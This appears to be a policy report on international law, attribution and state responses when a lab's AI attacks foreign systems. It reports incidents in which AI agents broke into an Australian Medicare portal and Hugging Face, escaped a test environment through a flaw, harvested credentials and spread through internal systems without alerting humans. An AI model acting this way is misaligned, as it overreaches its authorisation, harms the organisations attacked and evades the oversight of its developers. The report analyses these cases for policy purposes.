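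When a private lab's AI carries out an attack against the lab's own wishes, the attack almost certainly cannot be attributed to the lab's home state, which is separated from it by both the lab and the AI. The victim may then have suffered a serious injury that the law does not treat as the act of any state.

### The home state's duty of care

The victim can still accuse the home state of letting the operation happen. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, though it never found that Albania had laid the mines. It concluded that Albania must have known about them because it watched the channel closely. The Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers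 call this duty due diligence, and a state meets it by making reasonable efforts to prevent such acts, even if those efforts fail.

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does, while the United States and Britain have been more doubtful. In a 2015 UN report, government experts agreed only on a voluntary norm that states "should" not knowingly allow such use of their territory. The Tallinn experts accepted the duty, but most rejected any general obligation to monitor private networks or prevent attacks in advance.

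Most claims would therefore depend on what the home government knew. In Case A, it may not have known that a lab's AI was sabotaging a foreign training run, and if so it broke no duty while the sabotage was going on. One sensible first move for the victim is to send a formal notice with evidence, because the government can then no longer say it didn't know. Reporting laws have a similar effect, because they alert the home state to dangers earlier, after which it can't plead ignorance. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

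If the home state breached the duty, the victim could demand compensation and take countermeasures, but not every response would be lawful. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence, and the Court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty. A victim that broke into the lab's servers to find out what had happened would face the same objection, unless it could justify the break-in as a countermeasure.

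### Force against the lab itself

Some states also claim a right to use force on the territory of a state that is "unwilling or unable" to stop a private attacker. The UN Charter doesn't specify that an armed attack must come from a state. The Caroline, which British forces destroyed in 1837, was a private ship supplying rebels in Canada from the American shore. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the UN Security Council recognized the right of self-defense although the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, a private group. In 2014 the United States relied on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine when it bombed the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

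Mexico and Brazil are among the states that have objected to the doctrine. When Colombia raided a camp in Ecuador in 2008 and killed a guerrilla commander, the Organization of American States called the raid a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty. In 2005, the International Court of Justice rejected Uganda's claim that it had acted in self-defense in Congo, partly because the rebel attacks were not attributable to Congo. The court left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces.

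Even supporters of the doctrine agree that it requires an armed attack, which rules out Case A. The victims in Case C would also normally have to ask the home state to act first, unless asking was pointless or would give the lab time to finish the operation. They might set a deadline of a few hours because the AI could attack again. No government can inspect a large data center and decide what to do with it in that time, so an honest home state could miss the deadline and look unwilling.

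The lab's government might also be truly unable to stop the operation. No single police force could shut down an AI that has copied itself to rented servers in six countries. Bombing the lab would then achieve little, and the victims would have to make the same demand of all six governments. If the lab had the kind of hard power that Christiano worried about, its own government might not be able to stop it either.

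The precedents mostly involve strong states acting against weak ones. The closest to an exception is the 2011 American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. But the soldiers left within the hour and had not come for anything Pakistan valued. A missile strike on a laboratory in California or Hangzhou would be very different, whatever its legal justification, because the target would be something the United States or China values.

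### OpenAI's agent in Australia

The nearest real case began with a question about medical spending, during an internal OpenAI test on June 18, 2026 (early morning on June 19 in Australia). The agent being tested lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) bases its account on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

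There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public interface without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

The breach went unnoticed for 54 days, until OpenAI discovered it on August 11 during a review of past test and training runs. The company took another 30 days to tell the Australian government, as Daniel Stone calculates in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (2026). On September 10 it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The defense minister had met OpenAI's chief executive,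 Sam Altman, before the company notified the government, and later said he did not know what Altman had known at the time.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in New York on September 23 that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian public health website. He had called Altman to express Australia's "extreme concern" and complained that the company had taken far too long to report the breach, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). He also described the breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). The next day his department ordered a rapid review, which would cover whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient, according to PM&C's *Terms of Reference*. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally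 charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

OpenAI apologized on September 29, saying it had held back because it wanted to give a full account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. By then the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data from at least five federal and state websites. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

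The Australian government made its main response on November 10, when it accepted all 18 recommendations of its review and announced a new AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposal for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor". OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

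The measures Canberra announced targeted companies, not the United States, although The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that the breach had brought more scrutiny of technology ties between the two countries. Australia would have had a weak legal case against the United States anyway. Nothing suggests that Washington instructed or controlled the agent, or knew about the breach before OpenAI did, so both attribution and a claim under the Corfu Channel rule would have failed.

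### The other break-ins of 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face was more aggressive. It began with an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The company had deliberately switched off some safety filters and put the models in a test environment whose only link to the outside was a tool for installing software packages. On July 9 the models found a previously unknown flaw in that tool and used it to get out, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and two days later they broke in. They collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend.

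Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI learned of the problem only from that announcement and said five days later that the agents were its own. Both companies are American, so no foreign government had a reason to respond.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reported in July that its agents had compromised at least three organizations, and had disclosed a fourth incident by September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents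 involving its agents. No government is known to have treated any of these break-ins as an attack by the developer's home state.

There is little reason to expect the same calm after a pivotal act. The agent was trying to read statistics on the Australian portal. Nobody at OpenAI had set out to harm Australia, and the company eventually confessed, which the planners of a deliberate operation would be unlikely to do. Australia also relies on the United States for its defense and shares intelligence with it, so its government had good reason to treat this as one company's problem. An apology and a visit from the chief strategy officer might not have satisfied China if the same agent had entered a Chinese military research institute.

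The delays are a more worrying precedent. Even with a friendly government and a company that wanted to make amends, three months passed between the break-in and a phone call between leaders. In Case C, the victims would have to work out within days, perhaps hours, whether the home state was behind an attack that had disabled nine sites.

### What the home government could do

Once the operation is exposed, the home government's conduct is the best evidence of whether it approves. Prosecution is the most familiar way to show disapproval, and according to Ballard Spahr, Executive Order 14409 requires American officials to prioritize enforcement in this area. The case might be fairly simple if executives ordered the attack, but it might fail if the AI exceeded its orders. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports that the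 legal scholar Ryan Calo doubts a criminal case over the Hugging Face attack would succeed, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless. HSF Kramer sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which was written for people who know that they are breaking in. The firm expects claims for damages to be easier than prosecution.

The home state's prosecutors might drop the case for sound legal reasons, and the victim might conclude that officials had protected the lab. Australia's proposed offence would reduce this risk, because prosecutors would only have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable precautions. Arrests made for diplomatic reasons can also quickly lose their value as a signal of cooperation. Russia detained members of the ransomware gang REvil in January 2022 and said it was acting on an American request, but it invaded Ukraine the next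 month and the cooperation soon broke down.

Handing over evidence could be more persuasive, because the victim could check it. Stone notes that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organization needs. The volume may be large. OpenAI, for example, was searching about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misbehavior, using around 7,000 GPUs at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A home government would hesitate to give a rival the logs of a successful attack, since they would show how to repeat it, but it might let experts from a third country read them. If it refused even that, the victim would have reason to wonder what the logs contained.

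The government could also disown the operation. This is easy to do, and a guilty government would say the same, so the victim would want supporting evidence. A denial is more credible if the AI attacked the home state as well. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, an attack Washington is unlikely to have ordered. Paying for the damage can also make a denial credible. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the United States apologized and paid China $28 million for the building, as well as $4.5 million to the families and the injured.

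In Case C, seizing the lab may be the only way to stop a second attack quickly, but soldiers who take over the building also take over the AI. The home state then owns a system that has just disabled nine foreign data centers, and under Article 4 the state will answer for whatever the system does next. The victims could see the seizure as an arrest, or they could fear that the government was taking possession of a new weapon. The home state could ease that fear by shutting the system down in front of foreign inspectors, but its generals would probably advise against giving up a large military advantage while several angry countries were deciding whether to retaliate.

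The lab's home government might prefer to shield it, by refusing to cooperate and warning others to keep away. It might do so because much of its stock market depends on the company, or because it expects retaliation and the lab's AI is its best defense. Shielding the lab doesn't automatically make the attack an act of the state, but it gives the victims their best argument that the state is unwilling to act against the lab. In 2001 the United States demanded that the Taliban, who then ruled Afghanistan, hand over bin Laden and the rest of al-Qaeda's leadership. The Taliban refused, and less than four weeks after the September 11 attacks the United States was bombing their forces as well as al-Qaeda's camps.

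## Could the victim tell who had done it?

After September 11, American officials identified al-Qaeda within days, partly from the names on the passenger lists. An AI operation leaves no evidence that is as easy to use. The victim would have to establish that the failure was sabotage, that a particular AI system caused it, and that a particular person or government gave the order. This factual work is known as identification, and lawyers can argue about attribution only after it has produced a suspect.

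Each step in assigning blame adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators are 90% sure of sabotage. If it was sabotage, they are 80% sure that a certain lab's AI did it, and if that is right, they are 70% sure that the lab's government ordered it. The chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A minister who heard only the separate figures might think the case was much stronger.

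### Sabotage or an ordinary failure?

Nobody would mistake Case C for an accident, because nine data centers in several countries don't fail together by chance. In Case B, engineers might suspect a power surge at first, but they could examine the burned chips and the grid's control records. Case A, the spoiled training run, would be much harder to tell from an accident.

Large training runs often go wrong. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them due to hardware. Chips also sometimes produce wrong results without an error message. To find the cause of a bad run, engineers can repeat part of the training from a saved copy of the model on other machines. If the fault returns, they can compare the code and data with protected copies. They may then find a change that nobody remembers making, which could be sabotage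 or a colleague's forgotten mistake.

Suppose the developer in Case A thinks, before looking at the evidence, that 5% of failures this serious are sabotage. Its engineers then find a fault that is ten times as likely to appear in a sabotaged run as in one that failed for ordinary reasons. Out of 1,000 such failures, 50 would be sabotage and 950 would not. If the fault appears in 60% of the sabotaged runs and 6% of the others, it will appear in 30 sabotaged runs and 57 others. The probability of sabotage has therefore risen from 5% to 30 out of 87, or about 34%, but an ordinary failure is still nearly twice as likely.

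A quick way to do the calculation is to multiply odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a clue that multiplies the odds by ten makes them 10 to 19. The table shows the same calculation for other starting probabilities, including that of officials who were already half convinced that a rival was inside their labs.

| Probability of sabotage beforehand | After one tenfold clue | After two independent tenfold clues |
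|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |

The engineers and the officials can therefore agree on every fact in the case and still reach opposite conclusions. To become 95% sure of sabotage, someone who starts at 5% needs evidence that is 361 times as likely under sabotage as under an accident, while someone who starts at 50% needs evidence that is only 19 times as likely. High initial suspicion can be reasonable, since a government that has caught a rival doing this before should start higher. But nobody knows the true rate, because successful sabotage looks like bad luck and isn't counted. A second clue must also be independent of the first, so two oddities caused by the same bug should count only once.

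A skilled saboteur would choose a fault that is common in ordinary runs. The fault would then be about as likely with or without sabotage, so finding it should leave the probability of sabotage at 5%. Suspicious officials might instead take the lack of evidence as a sign of the attacker's skill, and it would be very hard to persuade them otherwise.

### Which system did it?

Investigators usually identify hackers by combining many weak clues. The security firm Conscia lists servers, malware, choice of targets, working hours and traces of language among them. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *AI is now a 'standard part of the attacker toolkit'* says that even attackers' lunch breaks helped, because they hinted at a time zone. AI agents can run around the clock, so that clue disappears. An expert attack also points less clearly to a state than it once did. Only the most sophisticated groups used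 to be able to run an attack from beginning to end, but Anthropic found that this is no longer true of the people who misuse its models.

A victim can even have trouble telling whether the attacker is a person. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, relays a Reuters report about an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. The agent tried to upload malicious code to a public software project, and the Texas student who caught it thought it was human.

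An AI operation still leaves some human traces, because people choose the targets and set up the software. In early July 2026, someone used up to eight AI agents against Taiwan's government for four days. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which uncovered the campaign, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used. It did not name a culprit, but its researchers found strong evidence that the operators used simplified Chinese, according to OODA Loop. Governments may know more than they make public. Taiwan's digital ministry said it had fully investigated the sources of the attack, but its statement did not mention China (Al-Monitor 2026).

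Even knowing which model was used would not have shown who used it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack about thirty organizations. Anthropic noticed because Claude runs on servers that the company can monitor for misuse. Such monitoring can provide valuable new evidence, but only if the company does it and reports what it finds. Lee complains that the makers of Chinese models don't report criminal use of their products.

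Attackers can also plant false clues. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put code in their malware that pointed to North Korea. AI may make this kind of forgery easier. It also creates false resemblances by accident, because unrelated groups that use the same model may produce similar code.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much good investigators can learn within days. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire attack. The company did not know which model the agents used, or whether that model was open-weight or ran on some company's servers.

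OpenAI, which owned the agents, didn't know either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave. After the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already canceled them because the attacker had used them, and only then did OpenAI realize that the attacker was its own system. If the same thing happened in Case C, the lab might deny responsibility in good faith and be wrong.

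AI also helps investigators. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through the full record of the attack, which took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A victim in Case C might have lost the machines it would need to do this. If the suspect was Chinese, Washington would also be reluctant to explain that a Chinese model had analyzed the evidence.

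### Who gave the order?

The attacked computers contain little evidence of who was responsible. Investigators need records of payments, contracts, intercepted conversations or an insider willing to talk. Such evidence does emerge, but slowly. Lee describes how the US Justice Department seized web domains in August 2026 from a hacking operation that had been running since 2018. The clients of the company behind it included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. Even a client list doesn't show which client, if any, wanted a particular break-in.

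If an AI exceeded its orders, the best evidence of that is inside the lab. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face attack independently. According to the Center for AI Safety, their report and OpenAI's describe about 1,200 agents, of which some 700 joined the attack. Some recognized that the people running the test had not intended it, and none alerted a human. Records like these can be strong evidence that nobody gave an order. But the lab's home state controls access to them, and a system that can break into a data center might also be able to alter a log.

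The excuse that an AI acted by itself has become easier to believe. American models have done so, and according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, the Chinese model Kimi K3 also used a configuration mistake in its test environment to reach outside systems. Neither Washington nor Beijing could now dismiss the excuse as absurd if the other offered it.

### What American officials wanted to know first

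RAND, an American research organization, has tested how much it would matter whether the victim could tell who was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, which lasted about two hours, the players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

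In the first turn, the players learned of a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were arriving from other countries. The players didn't learn who was responsible until the second turn, set a week later. Uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, for unknown reasons, and were now spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

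The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Of the 50, 17 were current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third group were junior analysts, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials.

In every run, the players argued about who had done it, because the answer determined what they wanted to do:

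- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

The players saw that they couldn't do all of this at once. The United States can't easily mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis.

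This was a role-playing exercise with American players, and Smith and colleagues don't report how many of them favored each option. RAND's analysts picked out the main themes from notes. Still, the conflict between the options doesn't depend on who played. The game also left out the hardest possibility for this report, that a foreign company's AI acted without its government's knowledge. If a Chinese lab's AI had disabled American sites in Case C, Washington would need Beijing's help to shut it down while suspecting Beijing of having sent it. A show of force near Taiwan would probably end that help, whether or not Beijing was responsible.

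### The Chinese ship

The players in the exercise at least knew that they didn't know who was responsible. But in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly acted against China on a false intelligence report. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and the military prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

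Menon (2026), in *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, summarizes what CNN's sources said about the mistake. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which went out through the usual military channels. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called the operation off.

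CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The account relies on anonymous sources, and the claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding might have led only to an angry protest. No AI had gone rogue here. Biddle (2026) points out in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that a person was supervising the system the whole time.

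In the second use of AI, I think no analyst reading the finished report could see how weak its basis was, because it looked like any other report. The same could happen with a report that names the lab behind a spoiled training run. A careful agency would go back to the original evidence before acting, as the officials eventually did with the ship. That is harder after an attack by AI agents, because there may be too many events for people to review, and they will need another AI to summarize what happened.

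### The wrong party, or a guilty one that escapes

Governments have suspected the wrong country before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them. In an AI crisis, a third country could also cause such a mistake deliberately to make two rivals fight.

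If the victim demands certainty about who was responsible before it retaliates, a guilty government can avoid any penalty by blaming its lab, and the lab can blame its AI. If that worked, other governments would have a reason to act through private companies and keep few records.

How sure the victim should be depends on how it plans to respond. If hitting an innocent country would be nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go unpunished, the victim should strike only when it is more than 90% sure. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, as they might be with a minor sanction, anything above 50% is enough. The 50% case described earlier could therefore justify a sharp diplomatic protest, but it is far too uncertain to justify an air strike.

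A victim that fears a second attack will accept weaker evidence of who was responsible, and will do so in the first few days, when the evidence is weakest. Letting the culprit go is far more dangerous if it may soon strike again. The players in RAND's exercise said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses.

When the victim is considering military force, hitting the wrong country is a worse mistake than letting a guilty one escape for now, because the guilty government may still be punished next year, when more evidence has come out. In the meantime, the victim can demand that the home state stop the system, preserve the logs and pay for the damage, whoever gave the order. An innocent government could agree to most of these demands, and meeting them would deprive a guilty one of much of what it had hoped to gain.

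### Would anyone believe a confession?

A lab is fairly believable if it confesses before anyone suspects it, because it could have kept quiet. In Case A, the victim might never have found out. A confession is less believable after the victim has traced the attack, particularly if the lab calls it an accident, since a lab that attacked deliberately would say the same.

An offer to investigate together is more useful if the accused makes it early, before it knows what evidence the victim has, and lets the victim choose the experts. Labs could prepare by regularly giving a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the logs afterward. The fingerprint would not reveal the logs' contents, but it also wouldn't prove that they were complete, and an order given in a minister's office would not appear in them. A joint investigation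 is therefore better at identifying the system that carried out the operation than the people who wanted it done.

OpenAI helped Hugging Face with its 23-page report on the July attack, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, and rival states would have much more to hide from each other than two American companies do. The victim would have to let foreign experts study its damaged data center and the model it had been training, which would show them how advanced its program was.

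Even a careful international investigation may not convince governments that don't want to accept its findings. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, killing 46 sailors. Experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden helped South Korean investigators recover parts of a torpedo and trace it to North Korea. North Korea denied responsibility and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China never endorsed the findings, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker.

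## How have states responded to attacks on strategic programs and data centers?

No government is known to have faced an attack meant to stop its AI program. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programs, which were also meant to keep a rival from getting a dangerous technology. In March 2026, Iran bombed commercial data centers, apparently the first state to do so.

### Iraq, 1981

On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French engineers were building near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel announced the raid the next day and said it had prevented Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. Iran had bombed the same research site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, as Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

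Iraq did not strike back after Israel's 1981 raid on its nuclear reactor. It was fighting Iran and had no missile that could reach Israel, so it took its complaint to the UN. Twelve days after the raid, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) strongly condemned Israel for a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Security Council's voting record shows that all 15 members, including the United States, supported the resolution. It stated that Iraq was entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions. The United States held up deliveries of fighter jets to Israel that summer and then resumed them. Farley argues in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* that the condemnation had little lasting effect and that the raid gradually came to be seen as respectable.

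Iraq's more important response was secret. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a nuclear weapons program that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was nearly able to build a bomb. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes several scholars who reached similar conclusions. One of them, Colin Kahl, argued that the raid showed Saddam Hussein how vulnerable Iraq was and gave his scientists a chance to organize the work better. The program's staff reportedly grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000.

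The reactor may not have been much of a threat. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter says that it was poorly suited to making plutonium and doubts that its loss delayed an Iraqi bomb by much. France had also promised to shut it down if it detected any attempt to use it for weapons, according to an article on the website of the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Still, nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor if there had been no raid. He invaded two neighbors in ten years, so he might eventually have wanted a bomb anyway.

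### Syria, 2007

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. The United States later said it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, but in 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

The Syrian government knew at once that the planes were Israeli. It announced only that its air defenses had fired on Israeli aircraft, which had dropped munitions on empty land. President Bashar al-Assad later said that the planes had hit an unused military building. Syria complained to the UN but neither pressed the Security Council to act nor retaliated militarily. It demolished the ruins within about five weeks and then put up another building on the site.

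After bombing a Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007, Israel made it easier for Assad not to retaliate by keeping quiet. Its leaders thought he could let the matter drop if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost, and they did not officially acknowledge the raid until March 2018. The United States withheld its intelligence about the reactor from the public for more than seven months after the raid.

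Assad had reason to stay silent because Syria had hidden the reactor from the IAEA and could hardly complain about losing it. A government that was concealing an AI program, perhaps in breach of a treaty, would have a similar reason. The private developer in Case A has less to hide, though it might not want its investors to know that someone had been inside its network for months. Silence would be harder for the government in Case B, which would have to explain a blackout and 12 deaths.

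### Stuxnet and the cyberattacks of 2012

Stuxnet is the nearest historical match to Case A. The malware changed the speed of the uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing operators recordings of normal readings. It probably ruined about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. Iranian engineers spent months replacing broken centrifuges without knowing why they were failing.

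A security company in Belarus discovered the Stuxnet malware in June 2010. That November, Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and the West, and in 2012 The New York Times described Stuxnet as a joint American and Israeli operation. Neither country has officially confirmed this. Lawyers later agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, but Iran's government never called it an armed attack or responded with missiles.

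On August 15, 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The next month, attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, which locked out customers on and off until the following spring. In 2016, the United States charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks and said they had worked for Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army.

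Many analysts think these attacks were Iran's response to Stuxnet. A leaked National Security Agency briefing from April 2013 partly supports this view. In it, the agency wrote that intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. But the hackers who attacked the banks cited an anti-Islamic video, and those who attacked Aramco cited Saudi policy. Iran also had newer grievances. Western governments had just tightened sanctions on its oil and banks, and in April 2012 malware had wiped computers at its oil ministry, which is a closer parallel to the Aramco attack than Stuxnet is. Iran was probably responding to the sanctions and cyberattacks together rather than to Stuxnet alone.

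If Iran attacked Aramco partly because of Stuxnet, it took more than two years to respond, and it needed some of that time to build up its hacking forces. A state that already had good hacking forces could respond to an AI operation much sooner. Even so, a lack of retaliation in the first month would not show that the victim had decided against it. The Aramco attack also suggests that the victim may choose a target in a country that took no part in the operation but is friendly with the suspects and easier to hurt.

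### Iran, June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel openly attacked Natanz and many other sites in Iran, killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran launched drones and missiles at Israel the same day. Over 12 days, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and killed about 30 people, while the attacks on Iran killed about 1,000.

The United States joined in on June 22 by bombing the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran answered the next day by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran had given warning, the Americans had moved most of their aircraft, and the attack hurt nobody. Iran pointed out that it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped heavy bombs. President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and announced a ceasefire within hours.

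Iran fought Israel as hard as it could but gave the United States a mostly symbolic reply. The announced attack let Iran's leaders tell their public that they had hit back, and it gave Trump an easy reason to stop. The United States had also helped by openly taking responsibility and saying its strikes were finished. An unidentified attacker can't give that assurance, and in Case C the victims would have little reason to believe it while three sites were still running.

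Iran also suspended cooperation with the IAEA, so outsiders knew less about its program after the attack than before. A country that lost several data centers could similarly refuse to let anyone inspect the rest, since an inspector's report might help the attacker find them.

### The war of 2026

The ceasefire lasted eight months. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with other senior officials. According to *Timeline* (2026), published by China's state news agency Xinhua, the IRGC fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases the same day. By March 3, an IRGC commander had claimed full control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil travels.

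This time Iran attacked its neighbors too. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes strikes on hotels, airports, apartment buildings and a financial district in the Gulf states. By March 16 the strikes had killed at least 11 civilians and injured 268, most of them migrant workers. On March 8 Iran's president apologized to the neighboring states and promised no more attacks on them. The same day, a military spokesman said that any place from which aggression against Iran originated was a legitimate target, and the attacks continued. Anyone negotiating with a victim state may get conflicting answers from its president and its generals.

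The two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8 and signed a memorandum on June 18 that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final peace, but the deal broke down within three weeks. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) reports that the United States carried out two rounds of strikes in retaliation for Iranian attacks on commercial ships. At the end of November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks remained stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. The war has killed thousands of people. Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) notes that half a year of fighting had not resolved the question of Iran's nuclear program.

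Iran's response was much less restrained than its reply to the United States in 2025, probably because the attackers had killed its leader and seemed to threaten the regime. Iran had also tried a limited reply in 2025, and the United States had attacked again anyway. The war is weak evidence of how a government would respond to an attack on data centers alone, which would be a much narrower operation. It is more relevant if the government believes, as Christiano thought it should, that whoever destroyed its chips could also destroy the state.

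### The Amazon data centers

Before sunrise on March 1, the second day of the war, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS rents computing power to other organizations. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. AWS first reported that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). On March 2, it said that drones had "directly struck" the two UAE sites. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires caused more damage.

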